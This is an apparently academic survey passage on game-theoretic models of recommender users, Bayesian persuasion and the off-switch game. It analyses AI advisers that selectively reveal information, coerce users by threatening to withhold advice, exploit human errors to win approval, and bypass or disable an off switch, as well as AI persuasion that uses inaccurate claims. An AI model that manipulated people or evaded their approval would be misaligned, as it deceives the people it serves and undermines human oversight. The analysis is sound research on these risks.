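Exaggeration also hurts other members of the group. When minority users behave more stereotypically than their tastes warrant, the platform learns a stereotype that fits members who behave naturally less well. Haupt and colleagues prove that, with two types of user, someone in a group that distorts its behaviour would be at least as well off if the rest of the group stopped. One remedy they propose is for the platform to promise to ignore mainstream viewing when it chooses recommendations. Minority users could then watch mainstream videos without worsening their recommendations.

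They also surveyed TikTok users through Amazon Mechanical Turk, and nearly 60 per cent said they actively curate their feeds. One respondent pressed "like" on animal videos and comedy when the feed became too dark, without necessarily enjoying the videos. Another watched videos in the "correct" categories to the end even when they were not interesting, and skipped the rest. These answers support the prediction that people over-consume content typical of their chosen type, but don't show whether minorities do so more than others.

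### A music player that ignored its listeners

Cen, Ilyas and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Strategization in Recommendation*, tested for strategization by observing people's behaviour. They recruited 750 participants and analysed data from 657, after excluding people who had technical problems, failed attention checks or produced extreme values. Participants used a custom music player for two five-minute sessions, in which they could like, dislike, skip or restart songs. The player chose songs at random regardless of these actions, so any difference between groups had to come from what the experimenters told them.

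In the *incentive condition*, half the participants read that an algorithm would learn their tastes and recommend songs to them at the end. The other half read that the study was about what the general population likes. For the first session, the experimenters told everyone to behave as they would on a service like Spotify. Before the second session, in the *information condition*, they told one group that the algorithm would now give more weight to likes and dislikes, told another that it would give more weight to listening time, and told the rest nothing about how it learned.

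A naive user should ignore both kinds of message, since neither changes how good a song is, but participants responded to both. On average, people told that likes mattered gave 2.9 more likes and dislikes than the group given no information, and people told that listening time mattered gave 3.0 fewer. These two groups averaged 11.7 and 6.4 likes and dislikes, a ratio of about 1.8, though the paper's abstract gives 1.9.

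The promise of recommendations raised likes and dislikes by 3.6, skips within the first five seconds of a song by 3.0, and clicks on the player's other controls by 6.9. Participants who were promised recommendations also spent less time on each song. These results are consistent with people giving up some enjoyment to provide more feedback, but the prospect of personal recommendations may also have made them take the task more seriously.

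Participants may have changed their behaviour because they were doing what they thought the researchers wanted, an effect called *experimenter demand*. Cen and colleagues give three reasons to doubt that this explains the results. Each participant saw only one version of the incentive, which made it hard to guess what the researchers were comparing. Some of the behaviour that changed, including clicks on the other controls, was not mentioned in the instructions. And the promise of recommendations increased fast skips by 5.6 among participants under 35, but by only 1.3 among older participants.

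These arguments are stronger for the effect of the incentive than for the effect of the information. Someone who hears that an algorithm will focus on listening time can infer that likes matter less, and an obliging participant would act on that. If participants were planning ahead, the information should also have mattered most to those who expected recommendations, since the others had none to improve. Cen and colleagues found no clear difference between the two groups. They suggest that participants brought habits from real platforms, which is plausible. But that would mean the information effect reflects habit or a wish to oblige at least as much as planning for future songs.

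In a survey afterwards, about 47 per cent of participants described strategizing on the platforms they normally use, 28 per cent said they did not, and the rest gave unclear answers. These figures are rough, because ChatGPT classified the free-text answers in ten separate sessions, and the reported standard deviation for the 47 per cent figure is 19 percentage points. One participant hated a particular Blink-182 song but marked it as liked in the player to get similar bands. Others use private browsing or keep several accounts so that a link from a friend won't affect their recommendations. The study did not test whether these tactics improve people's recommendations.

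### How much do ordinary users plan?

Boutilier, Mladenov and Tennenholtz (2023), in *Modeling Recommender Ecosystems*, expect users to behave strategically only to a limited extent, if at all. They think most people choose the recommendation they like best at the time, perhaps with some randomness, and rarely consider the equilibrium of a system that also contains other users, creators and advertisers. They expect more strategic behaviour from creators and sellers, who choose what to offer partly based on what they expect rivals to do.

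Part of the disagreement is about the word "strategic". Boutilier and colleagues consider a listener who picks a track she doesn't prefer so that the system will offer more songs by the same artist. If she takes the recommendation policy as fixed, or believes it serves her interests, they say she is merely planning within an environment that the policy determines. They might call her strategic if she thought the system was promoting certain content regardless of her interests and tried to stop it. On this definition, the horror fan and most of the music-player participants are planners. They are still strategic in the broader sense, because they anticipate how the AI will respond and would change their plans if the algorithm changed.

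The prediction that people mostly choose what they like best at the moment fits less well with the music experiment, which came a year later. But participants in that experiment were told how the algorithm supposedly worked, whereas users of real platforms have to guess. Its averages also can't show how many people changed their behaviour. Some users clearly do act strategically to train the algorithm, but it is still unknown how much of the activity on a large platform is strategic.

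### When the user leads

In the games of Cen and Haupt, the platform commits first and the user adapts. *The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (Shirali, 2025) reverses the order. Users are the Stackelberg leaders: they commit to habits, and an algorithm that maximises engagement best-responds to them. Shirali justifies this order on the grounds that a modern platform observes enough behaviour to infer its users' habits. Similarly, in the cursor experiments, the person led when the machine adapted quickly. Either order can be realistic for a recommender, because its model of a user may change within minutes while its basic design stays the same for months.

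In Shirali's model, users have inconsistent preferences. A reflective "system 2" decides whether to engage with an item, and an impulsive "system 1" decides how long the engagement lasts. In one example, a user wants calm music while she works, but she is also a fan of a singer whose songs are distracting and hard to turn off. The algorithm can offer her either kind of music.

Suppose she listens for 20 minutes on average when she accepts the singer and 10 when she accepts calm music. On reflection, she judges the singer to be worth $r_a = 3$ to her while she works, and calm music $r_b = 4$. If she accepts everything, the algorithm gets more listening time by recommending the singer. Calm music becomes the better recommendation for the algorithm only if she accepts the singer less than half the time.

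How much she gives up by doing this depends on the algorithm's other users. If enough of them want calm music, her willingness to refuse the singer is enough to make the algorithm start with calm music. If most are fans of the singer, the algorithm starts with the singer, and she has to refuse. Those fans never refuse, so her refusal shows the algorithm that she isn't one of them, and it switches to calm music. She gives up a payoff of 3 now to get 4 instead of 3 at every later step.

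Let $\gamma$ be the weight she gives to each interaction relative to the one before it. Refusing is worthwhile if

$$\frac{\gamma\, r_b}{1-\gamma} > \frac{r_a}{1-\gamma}$$

which means that $\gamma$ must exceed $r_a/r_b$, or 0.75 here. Shirali restates this as a condition on her *effective horizon*, $\tau = 1/(1-\gamma)$, which is roughly the number of interactions she takes into account:

$$\tau > \frac{r_b}{r_b - r_a}$$

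The right-hand side is the *critical horizon*, which Shirali uses to measure what he calls the burden of alignment. In this example it is 4 interactions. If the singer were worth 3.9 instead of 3, it would be 40, because each later interaction would make up for so little of what the user gave up.

A user who plans less far ahead accepts the singer every time. The algorithm then has no reason to offer anything else, and she loses 1 per interaction for as long as she keeps listening. A user with a long enough horizon loses only a fixed total. Shirali describes the algorithm as aligning the short-sighted user to its own objective, even though she is the leader. Leading doesn't protect her because she gives later interactions too little weight when choosing her best policy. The algorithm in this model uses only acceptances and refusals, so it can't distinguish her from someone who truly wants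 the singer while working.

Shirali then adds a small button that does nothing except cost the user a little effort, $c$, which the algorithm can observe. Without the button, she can show that she doesn't want the singer only by refusing the music and losing its whole value. With it, she can press the button whenever the singer comes up and still accept nearly half of those offers. If $\rho$ is the ratio of the two average listening times, here 10/20, the critical horizon becomes

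$$\frac{r_b - (\rho\, r_a - c)}{r_b - r_a}$$

With $c = 0.1$, the threshold is a horizon of 2.6 interactions instead of 4. A user with a horizon of 3 would give in to the singer without the button but can steer the algorithm with it. A user with a horizon of 2 still gives in and doesn't press it. The advantage shrinks as $c$ rises and would disappear at $c = 1.5$, so the button has to be easy to use. The model also needs $c$ to be above zero, although a real "not interested" button would presumably work just as well if pressing it took no effort and only people who meant it pressed it.

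These results are purely theoretical and rest on strong assumptions. Users must know what each kind of content is worth to them, and the algorithm must have full information about the strategy of every type of user and respond optimally. The model also treats the reflective system's judgement as the user's true interest, which is reasonable for someone trying to work but is still a value judgement.

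The values $r_a$ and $r_b$ stay fixed throughout a session, so the algorithm can exploit the user's weakness for the singer but cannot change what she values. If repeated exposure raised $r_a$, her critical horizon would get longer as the singer's value approached that of calm music. Once she valued the singer more than calm music, she would have no reason to steer, and the burden of alignment would disappear because her preferences had changed to suit the algorithm.

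## Bayesian persuasion: an AI that chooses what a person learns

An AI adviser often has information that people lack, so it can influence them through what it tells them. Economists model this as a game between a *sender*, who controls the information, and a *receiver*, who acts on it. In the standard version, the receiver knows that the sender chose the information to serve his own interests, and she draws the correct conclusions from it. *Bayesian Persuasion* (Kamenica and Gentzkow, 2011) showed that the sender can often still gain.

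### The prosecutor and the judge

In their main example, a judge gets a payoff of 1 for a correct verdict and 0 for a wrong one. A prosecutor gets 1 for a conviction and 0 for an acquittal, whether or not the defendant is guilty. Both begin with the same *prior*, a probability of 0.3 that the defendant is guilty.

The prosecutor decides how to investigate, such as which witnesses to call and which forensic tests to order, and must by law report the full result. An investigation amounts to a *signal rule*, which gives the probability of each possible result for a guilty defendant and for an innocent one. The prosecutor commits to the rule before he sees the result, and the judge knows the rule. She uses Bayes' rule to update her prior to a *posterior*, her probability of guilt after seeing the result. She convicts if the posterior is at least 0.5, where a tie at exactly 0.5 again goes in favour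 of the player who commits, the prosecutor.

The prosecutor's best investigation always incriminates a guilty defendant, and incriminates an innocent one with probability 3/7. The judge then reasons as follows:

$$P(\text{incriminating}) = 0.3 + 0.7 \times \tfrac{3}{7} = 0.6, \qquad P(\text{guilty} \mid \text{incriminating}) = \frac{0.3}{0.6} = 0.5$$

An incriminating result is just enough to make the judge convict, so she convicts 60 per cent of defendants even though she knows that only 30 per cent are guilty.

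| Investigation | Convictions | Correct verdicts |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0% | 70% |
| Fully informative | 30% | 100% |
| Prosecutor's best | 60% | 70% |

Out of 100 defendants, the judge convicts 30 guilty people and 30 innocent ones, and acquits 40 innocent ones. She gets 70 verdicts right, the same number as if she had acquitted everyone without an investigation. The evidence can't make her worse off, because she could ignore it, but here it doesn't help her. The innocent people she convicts are worse off, but they are not players in the game.

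### Why beliefs must average to the prior

Before the judge sees any result, her expected posterior has to equal her prior. If she expected the evidence to raise her estimate on average, she would already have reason to raise it. With $\mu_0$ for the prior and $\mu_s$ for the posterior after result $s$, the condition is

$$\sum_s P(s)\,\mu_s = \mu_0$$

In the example, an exonerating result comes up 40 per cent of the time and lowers the probability she assigns to guilt to 0, while an incriminating result raises it to 0.5. Weighted by how often they occur, these posteriors average to her prior, since $0.4 \times 0 + 0.6 \times 0.5 = 0.3$. Kamenica and Gentzkow prove that Bayes' rule places no other restriction on the sender. For any set of posteriors that averages to the prior, some signal rule produces them.

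This also shows why the prosecutor can't win a conviction more than 60 per cent of the time. Every conviction needs a posterior of at least 0.5, so if he wins convictions with probability $c$, the average posterior is at least $0.5c$. That average has to equal the prior, 0.3, so $c$ is at most 0.6.

A geometric version of the argument, which also works for other payoffs, uses a graph of the sender's payoff against the receiver's belief. For the prosecutor, the graph is flat at 0 until the belief reaches 0.5, where it jumps to 1. If a rule leads to two possible posteriors, a straight line joins the graph's points at those posteriors, and his expected payoff is the line's height at the prior. His highest possible expected payoff at any prior is therefore the height of the *concave envelope*, the lowest curve that never dips below the graph and never bends upwards. Here the envelope is $2\mu$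 up to a belief of 0.5 and 1 from there on. At a prior of 0.3, the envelope's height is 0.6 and the graph's is 0, so he gains 0.6 from persuasion.

The prosecutor gains because the judge convicts only if her belief in guilt reaches a threshold. She acquits at 0.3 and would also acquit at 0, so he loses nothing when a result clears the defendant completely. The fall in her belief in those cases allows it to rise in the others. If his payoff were the probability she assigns to guilt, the graph of his payoff against her belief would be a straight line, and no investigation would raise his average payoff.

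The sender influences the receiver only through beliefs. Kamenica and Gentzkow assume that the sender cannot change the receiver's payoffs, so the judge wants correct verdicts throughout, and the model includes no preference influence.

### An AI in the sender's place

Dughmi and Xu (2016), in *Algorithmic Bayesian Persuasion*, describe a financial adviser whose role an AI system could easily fill. An investor chooses between two stocks. Each stock's short-term return is equally likely to be low (0), moderate (slightly more than 1) or high (2). In the long term, moderate stocks return 1 and the others return 0. The investor cares only about short-term returns, and the adviser cares only about long-term ones.

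If the adviser tells her everything or nothing, her expected long-term return is 1/3. The adviser can raise this to 5/9 by recommending the moderate stock when there is exactly one and otherwise picking a stock at random. She has reason to follow the recommendation, since the recommended stock also has a slightly higher expected short-term return. But her expected short-term return is then about 1, compared with about 1.44 under full information. The adviser has improved her long-term results while lowering the short-term return she is pursuing, and the model leaves open whether this helps her overall.

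Harris, Talwalkar and colleagues (2021), in *Bayesian Persuasion for Algorithmic Recourse*, apply the model to people whom an algorithm assesses, such as loan applicants. *Recourse* means advice on how to get a better decision. The bank keeps its scoring rule secret but recommends an action to the applicant, and it announces how it will choose recommendations before it trains the scoring rule. An applicant with features $x_0$ who takes action $a$ gets

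$$u(a,\theta) = \operatorname{sign}\big((x_0 + \Delta x(a))^\top \theta\big) - c(a)$$

where $\Delta x(a)$ is the resulting change in her features, $\theta$ contains the weights of the scoring rule, and $c(a)$ is the cost of the action. The first term is 1 for approval and −1 for rejection. The bank may only use recommendations that are *incentive-compatible*, meaning that an applicant who receives one expects to do at least as well by following it as by doing anything else.

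The numbers from the judge example also work for a hypothetical loan. Suppose the applicant thinks there is a 0.3 probability that the scoring rule is strict and will approve her only if she pays off a debt, and a 0.7 probability that it is lenient and will approve her either way. Paying leaves her better off by 1 if the rule is strict and worse off by 1 if it is lenient, so she will pay only if she thinks the probability that it is strict is at least 0.5. A bank that wants debts paid can recommend payment whenever the rule is strict and 3/7 of the time when it is lenient. She then pays 60 per cent of the time, and half of those payments are unnecessary.

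Her expected payoff is 0.4, the same as with no advice, while full disclosure would give her 0.7. Harris and colleagues prove that neither side is worse off on average when the bank uses its best incentive-compatible recommendations. As the example shows, this guarantees the applicant only that advice is no worse for her than no advice. The bank can gain a great deal. In simulations based partly on real credit data, its best policy did much better than either full disclosure or none.

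### Naive and sophisticated receivers

The judge gives incriminating evidence limited weight because she knows how often the investigation incriminates innocent people. Many people may not make that allowance. Guo and Spiess (2026), in *Algorithmic Feature Highlighting for Human–AI Decision-Making*, study an algorithm that sees every feature of a case, such as a job application or a medical file, and shows a person at most $k$ of them. Let $X$ be the full list of features, $I$ the set that the algorithm shows, and $\sigma$ its selection rule. A *sophisticated* receiver takes into account why she is seeing these features, and a *naive* one updates only on their values:

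$$\text{sophisticated: } P(X \mid X_I,\ \sigma(X) = I) \qquad\qquad \text{naive: } P(X \mid X_I)$$

The difference matters a great deal for persuasion. Suppose a buyer cares about a laptop's battery and screen, each good with probability one half, and a shopping assistant mentions only one of them, choosing a good one whenever it can. A naive buyer who hears that the battery is good still thinks the screen is equally likely to be good or bad, and expects 1.5 good features. A sophisticated buyer knows that the assistant may have mentioned the battery because the screen is poor, and expects 1.33. In the quarter of cases where the assistant mentions a bad feature, the sophisticated buyer concludes that both are bad, while the naive buyer still expects half a good feature. Over many laptops, the sophisticated buyer's estimates average 1, which is correct, while the naive buyer's average 1.25.

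The assistant has told the naive buyer nothing false, yet her beliefs no longer average to her prior. A sender can therefore push naive receivers' beliefs in one direction on average, which is impossible with the judge. This is manipulation in the sense that it depends on faulty reasoning, whereas the prosecutor's investigation succeeds with a judge who makes no mistakes.

Guo and Spiess assume that the algorithm and the person have the same goal, and find that the person can still make large errors if she doesn't interpret the algorithm's reports as it expects. To illustrate their example, suppose a buyer wants to estimate the cost of two repairs to a flat. In thousands of pounds, the small repair costs 0 or 1 and the large one costs 0 or 9, with all four combinations equally likely. The algorithm can report only one cost. It reports the small repair if the total is odd and the large one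 if the total is even. A sophisticated buyer takes this rule into account and can always work out both costs. If she hears that the small repair costs 0, she knows the total is odd, so the large one must cost 9. A naive buyer who hears the same report ignores the rule and guesses 4.5 for the large repair. Her average squared error is 10.25, compared with 0.25 if the algorithm had always reported the large repair. This gap grows without limit as the higher possible cost of the large repair increases.

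Optimising for naive readers also has a drawback, since a sophisticated reader could have learned more from a rule designed for her. But she never does worse than a naive reader would, so the simpler design is safer, and it is also easier to compute. Finding the best rule for sophisticated readers is NP-hard, meaning no known method solves it efficiently as the problem grows, even if every feature is a yes or no and the algorithm shows just one. For naive readers, the algorithm can try every small set of features and pick the one that leads the reader closest to the truth.

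In a simulation with data on about 1,500 homes around Minneapolis and St Paul, choosing up to ten features separately for each home cut the loss by more than half compared with showing the same features for every home. It also did better than showing all 43 features other than the price. The algorithm has access to the whole record, so it can leave out accurate facts that would push a reader's estimate the wrong way. An algorithm with another goal could use the same search to push the estimate to suit that goal. Guo and Spiess acknowledge that a misaligned designer could deceive people by choosing which features to show, though not by misstating them.

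### When the adviser will be needed again

*Bayesian Persuasion in Sequential Decision-Making* (Gan, Majumdar and colleagues, 2021) extends persuasion to a Markov decision process in which an app advises a user at every step. In a small example, the user tries one of two options. One gives her a reward of 1 and the other a reward of −1. Which option is better changes at random each time, and only the app can detect it. After each try, she can return for another or move on to a final stage, where the app's owner wants her to go. Rewards at each step count half as much as those at the step before.

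If the app always reveals the better option, a user who looks only one step ahead accepts the tip and moves on, and the owner's payoff is 6. A far-sighted user keeps going back for more free tips, and the owner's payoff is only 4/3. The app could make its tips less accurate, for instance by naming the better option only 10 per cent of the time and picking one at random otherwise. Or it could keep the tips perfect and threaten to stop them for good if the user doesn't move on when advised, which makes a far-sighted user act like a short-sighted one.

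The threat doesn't change her beliefs about the options. It works because she values future advice, so withdrawing it punishes her. Planning ahead helped Shirali's listener, who could give up a song now to get better ones later. Here, planning ahead first helps the user get more from the app, and then lets the app influence her by threatening to withdraw its advice. The best signals are much harder to calculate for far-sighted users than for short-sighted ones, and Gan and colleagues show that even approximating them for far-sighted users is NP-hard. The app can avoid this difficulty by using the threat, which it can compute efficiently.

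### How well the assumptions fit an assistant

The prosecutor's result depends on his commitment. If he could report "guilty" whatever he found, a rational judge would ignore him, as Dughmi and Xu point out, and he would get no convictions. Kamenica and Gentzkow list settings where commitment is realistic, including drug trials that companies must register in advance. Commitment is not realistic for an assistant that its developer keeps retraining, though reputation can partly replace commitment if the parties deal with each other many times.

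A sender without full commitment gains at most as much as a committed one, so 60 per cent remains a ceiling if the receiver reasons correctly. Kamenica (2019) notes that the outcome is also the same as with full commitment if the sender publicly decides how much to find out and may then withhold results, provided that what he discloses is verifiable. A chatbot that can make up a statistic doesn't meet this condition unless users check its claims.

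The common prior is just as fragile. If the judge's prior were 0.2 instead of 0.3, the prosecutor's rule would raise her belief only to about 0.37, and she would acquit everyone. To persuade her to convict, he could incriminate at most a quarter of the innocent. In *Sequential Information Design*, Bernasconi, Castiglioni and colleagues (2022) study a sender who must learn the relevant probabilities while giving advice. They prove that no algorithm can guarantee, even with high probability, advice worth following in every round. An algorithm can only keep the receiver's total loss growing more slowly than the number of rounds. In their model she follows the advice throughout, so she bears part of the loss while the sender learns.

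Differing priors can also make persuasion easier. In *Bayesian persuasion with heterogeneous priors*, Alonso and Câmara consider a politician who can't raise a bureaucrat's average effort with any experiment if they share a prior, but may be able to if their priors differ. The averaging rule holds only under the receiver's own prior, so a sender with a different prior can expect an experiment to change the receiver's average estimate. If a prosecutor believes the probability of guilt is 0.6 and the judge believes it is 0.3, he expects an investigation that fully reveals the truth to double her average estimate.

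Finally, the receiver has to know the signal rule. The judge can work with two numbers, 1 and 3/7, but nobody can list every reply a chatbot might give and how likely each would be if the facts were different. Frey and Ethayarajh (2026), in *Mecha-nudges for Machines*, observe that specifying the rule or computing exact Bayesian updates becomes intractable with free-form text. A user might still be sophisticated in a rough way, for example by discounting praise from a shop's own assistant, but whether people do this is an empirical question.

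### Measured persuasion by conversational AI

Conversational AI can change people's stated opinions. *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 conversations. In the first three, participants rated their agreement with a UK policy stance from 0 to 100, chatted by text with a human or AI persuader, and then rated their agreement again. The control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated. The experimenters instructed the AI systems to persuade by providing information, and offered most of the human persuaders prizes of up to £1,000.

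| Human persuaders | Shift they caused (points) | AI's lead over them (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Random laypeople | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |
| The same debaters after coaching | 9.7 | 4.1 |

The debaters had chosen the stances themselves and researched them for about eight hours. During the coaching, they practised against the AI and could see what it would have written at any point in their past conversations.

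The AI lost its lead over the coached debaters when the experimenters made it write messages of about 55 words after a delay of about 90 seconds, instead of almost 300 words immediately. It then made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37. Across the groups, the average number of claims closely predicted persuasion. This suggests that the AI won by providing more information. But the restriction changed length, speed and the number of claims together, so it can't isolate the effect of the claims.

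Inaccurate claims were about as closely associated with persuasion as accurate ones, and people whose partner made more false claims were hardly more likely to feel that their partner had lied. In the fourth experiment, participants could donate some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children, and those who had talked to the AI gave about 15 pence more than those who had talked to professional canvassers.

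Most of the effect on opinions had worn off when Hackenburg and colleagues contacted participants again five to ten months later. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' from 7.3 to 0.4, which was too small to detect. Neither the AI nor the human persuaders had a detectable effect on a new donation decision about four and a half months later.

Either naive or rational receivers could have produced these results. The AI argued for a fixed stance, and opinions moved towards it by about 13 points on average. A rational receiver's beliefs should average to her prior, but only across all the ways the facts could have turned out. The experiments used only ten stances, which the debaters had picked because they expected to argue them well. If the case for those stances was stronger than most people realised, careful Bayesians would have moved in the same direction.

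The weak response to false claims is also ambiguous. A naive listener would accept them, but a sophisticated listener who couldn't check facts during a 14-minute chat might discount true and false claims equally. The effect also faded, which fits poorly with perfect Bayesian updating because a rational person with a perfect memory should not expect her new opinion to drift back. Forgetting could explain the fading, as could counterarguments people came across later.

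The experimenters could not tell these explanations apart because they did not record what participants believed about specific facts before and after the conversation, or how participants thought their partner selected its arguments. Participants were not told whether they were talking to a human or an AI. An agreement rating also combines what someone thinks a policy will do with how much she cares about the results. The donations raise the same problem, because the AI was instructed to explain what a gift achieves. Someone who gave more may have come to believe that her money would do more good, without caring more about children.

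## Why models of a fully rational human cannot represent manipulation

Many game-theoretic models assume that the person is fully rational, whereas experiments like those of Hackenburg and colleagues leave open how well people reason. Models that assume full rationality cannot represent manipulation, meaning influence that succeeds because the person reasons wrongly or is wrong about how the AI behaves.

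### The argument

The argument has four premises about a fully rational player. Her preferences are fixed, so nothing the AI does changes how she values an outcome. She updates her beliefs by Bayes' rule. In equilibrium she knows the AI's policy, so she knows how likely the AI would be to send each message if the facts were different. She always takes the action with the highest expected payoff.

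Fixed preferences rule out preference influence immediately, and the other premises rule out manipulation. Suppose the AI can only send messages. Someone who knows its policy can treat it like a medical test with a known error rate, so she is in the position of a lone decision maker who reads the result and acts. Let $\omega$ stand for the facts, $a$ for her action, $u$ for her payoff and $s$ for the message. Then

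$$\sum_s P(s)\,\max_a \mathbb{E}[u(a,\omega)\mid s]\ \ge\ \max_a \mathbb{E}[u(a,\omega)]$$

The left side is her expected payoff if she chooses after reading the message, and the right side is her payoff if she chooses without it. The left side can't be smaller because she could always ignore the message, as the judge could ignore the prosecutor's evidence. Free information therefore never lowers a lone decision maker's expected payoff.

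The fully rational human also makes no systematic errors that the AI could exploit. Half of the claims to which she assigns a probability of 0.5 are true, whatever the AI's motives for making them. In *Towards a Theory of Deception*, Ettinger and Jehiel (2005) likewise conclude that nobody can deceive an agent who perfectly understands the other side's strategy.

Part of this is true by definition, since an AI can't exploit mistakes that a person never makes. The inequality is more substantial because it limits the harm messages can do even when the sender is hostile.

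### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) applies the rule about free information to an AI deciding whether to consult a person. The AI is considering an action worth $U$ to her, and only she knows $U$. It can act at once, switch itself off for a payoff of 0, or propose the action and let her approve it or switch the AI off. The AI's only goal is to maximise her payoff.

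Suppose $U$ is 1 with probability 0.6 and −1 with probability 0.4. Acting at once has an expected value of $0.6 - 0.4 = 0.2$. If the AI defers to a rational person, she approves the action when $U$ is 1 and blocks it when $U$ is −1, which raises the expected value to 0.6. Deferring helps because her decision reveals the sign of $U$. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring to a rational person is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better whenever the AI thinks $U$ could be either positive or negative.

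This works only if her answer depends on $U$. If the AI models her as part of the environment, approving with some fixed probability $q$ regardless of the action's value, deferring is worth $0.2q$. That is never more than 0.2, so the AI has no reason to ask.

Now let her make the wrong choice with probability $e$. Deferring is worth

$$0.6(1-e) - 0.4e = 0.6 - e$$

which falls below 0.2 once $e$ exceeds 0.4, and the AI then acts without asking. More generally, an AI that gives the action a probability $p$ of being good, with $p$ at least one half, defers as long as $e$ is below $1-p$. In other words, it asks only if she is wrong less often than it would be by acting. An AI that is 90 per cent sure tolerates an error rate of only 10 per cent. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking an unaccompanied toddler to preschool, which should not offer the toddler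 an off switch. *The Veto Variable* (2026) draws attention to another condition. If the AI could get the same information elsewhere, it might prefer to disable the switch, find out, and only then decide.

The AI in this game has no motive to manipulate the person, because it shares her payoff. Suppose instead that it gets 1 whenever the action goes ahead, and that it must ask her approval but can word the request as it likes. If she is rational and knows $U$, she approves 60 per cent of requests however the AI words them. If persuasive wording leads her to approve 30 per cent of the harmful requests, her approval rate rises to 72 per cent and her expected payoff drops from 0.6 to 0.48. The AI's gain comes entirely from her mistakes, so a model that sets $e$ to zero assumes that she can't be manipulated.

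### Mistakes rewritten as preferences

A modeller can account for a person's mistakes and still treat her as rational by changing what she wants. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of The Off-Switch Game* (Wängberg, Böörs and colleagues, 2017) replaces a person who errs with probability $e$ with a rational person whose utility is random. She maximises $U$ with probability $1-e$ and $-U$ with probability $e$. Because she has only two options, maximising $-U$ leads to the same choice as making a mistake.

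Deferring is still worth $0.6 - e$ to the AI by the formula in the paper's proof, although the printed theorem has the wrong probability in the term for harmful actions. The paper's method has the advantage of working for any beliefs the AI might have about $U$, and for people who err more often on bad actions than on good ones.

As a description of the person, however, the rewritten model treats her mistakes as preferences. If $e = 0.3$, deferring gives her an average of 0.3 measured by $U$, but 0.54 measured by the utilities the rewritten model assigns her, because every harmful action she approves by mistake now counts as a success. Similarly, the harmful requests she approved because of the slick wording become requests she wanted to approve, and an observer might conclude that the AI had changed her preferences.

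Wängberg and colleagues avoid this mistake. Their AI still works for $U$ and treats the person who maximises $-U$ as an opponent, but it can do so only because the modellers specified $U$ separately. As *The Veto Variable* notes, nobody can infer both what people want and how rational they are from behaviour without normative assumptions. *On Corrigibility and Alignment in Multi Agent Games* (2025) uses separate random variables for what the person prefers and whether she acts rationally, but the modeller has to supply both probabilities.

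Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025), in *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, object that modelling an irrational person as someone who minimises her own utility is counterintuitive. In their model, she compares pairs of options, such as risottos with different amounts of butter, and tends to confuse options that are about equally good. The AI estimates her utility from these comparisons. It can distinguish her preferences from her errors because the model assumes the form and size of those errors.

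### How a rational person can still lose

An AI can harm a rational person without manipulating her. For example, it can coerce her, as Gan and colleagues' advice app did by threatening to withhold its tips. The inequality doesn't cover coercion because it assumes that the AI affects only what she knows, not what happens after she acts.

Information can also hurt rational people when others react to it. Suppose a flood will hit one of two neighbouring houses, equally likely to be either, and the owners plan to insure each other by splitting the damage. If a public forecast names the house before they sign, the owner of the other house backs out. If both owners dislike risk, both would have preferred beforehand that there be no forecast. *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games* (Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2024) cites older work showing that common knowledge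 can leave every player worse off when their interests compete, and that extra information is harmless in a class of games that includes those where all players have the same payoff.

A rational person can also be wrong on a particular occasion. The judge's beliefs are right on average, yet she convicts some innocent people. Emmons and colleagues show that someone who knows an AI's policy can keep *calibrated* beliefs, meaning that her probabilities match how often things turn out to be true, even if the AI hides some of what she would otherwise see. They therefore call such hiding "interference" rather than "deception". That is a reasonable way to classify a policy, but the policy can still mislead someone in the one case that matters to her.

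*Deceived while Rational* (Crawford, 2019) argues that equilibrium combines rational choice with a much stronger assumption, that players' beliefs about each other are consistent. Its example is a simplified version of D-Day. The Allies placed a fake invasion force in the Thames Estuary to suggest that they would attack Calais. In equilibrium, the Germans would have ignored a message that was so easy for an enemy to send, but they overdefended Calais, and the Allies landed in Normandy. A commander who chooses the best response to his beliefs can still be deceived if he is wrong about how his opponent behaves.

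Crawford also describes a betting experiment by Brocas and colleagues, in which many people failed to take the other player's policy into account. One of three states, A, B or C, is true, each with equal probability. Player 1 learns only whether the state is C, and player 2 learns only whether it is A. Each can bet or pass. If either passes, both get 10, and if both bet, they get these payoffs:

| | A | B | C |
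|---|---|---|---|
| Player 1 | 25 | 5 | 20 |
| Player 2 | 0 | 30 | 5 |

If player 1 learns that the state is not C, betting seems to be worth 15 on average. But player 2 won't bet in state A, where he would get 0, so the bet can go ahead only in state B, where player 1 gets 5. She should therefore pass unless the state is C. Player 2 can work this out and should pass as well, since he gets only 5 in state C. Nobody should bet, yet half of the participants did. Limited depth of reasoning is one explanation.

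### An AI that knows something the person doesn't

In the original off-switch game, the person knows everything the AI knows. *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops this assumption but keeps the person rational and the payoffs shared. In the paper's example, a user wants to delete some files. She knows which version of the operating system she has, and the AI knows whether the code for the job is legacy or modern. All four combinations are equally likely, and not running the code is worth 0.

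| Payoff if the code runs | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | 3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | 5 |

If the AI always asks, the human refuses on version 1.0, where the code is worth −1 on average, and approves on version 2.0. Their expected payoff is 1. If the AI instead runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code, their expected payoff rises to 7/4. The AI then bypasses a perfectly rational person half the time, and she is better off on average. When it asks, she can also infer that the code is modern.

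Giving the human more information doesn't necessarily make the AI ask her more often. In a variant with versions 1.0, 1.1 and 2.0, the AI always asks if she sees only the first digit of the version number. If she sees the whole number, the AI's best policy is to run one of the two types of code without asking, and the expected payoff rises from 1 to 4/3. Garber and colleagues also consider a person who draws no conclusions from the AI's decision to ask. Giving such a person more information can lower the expected payoff, even though she and the AI want the same thing.

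None of this is manipulation, because the AI does not exploit any mistake. But it means that an AI may interfere with its off switch even when the person is rational and the AI has good intentions.

### Models of people who make mistakes

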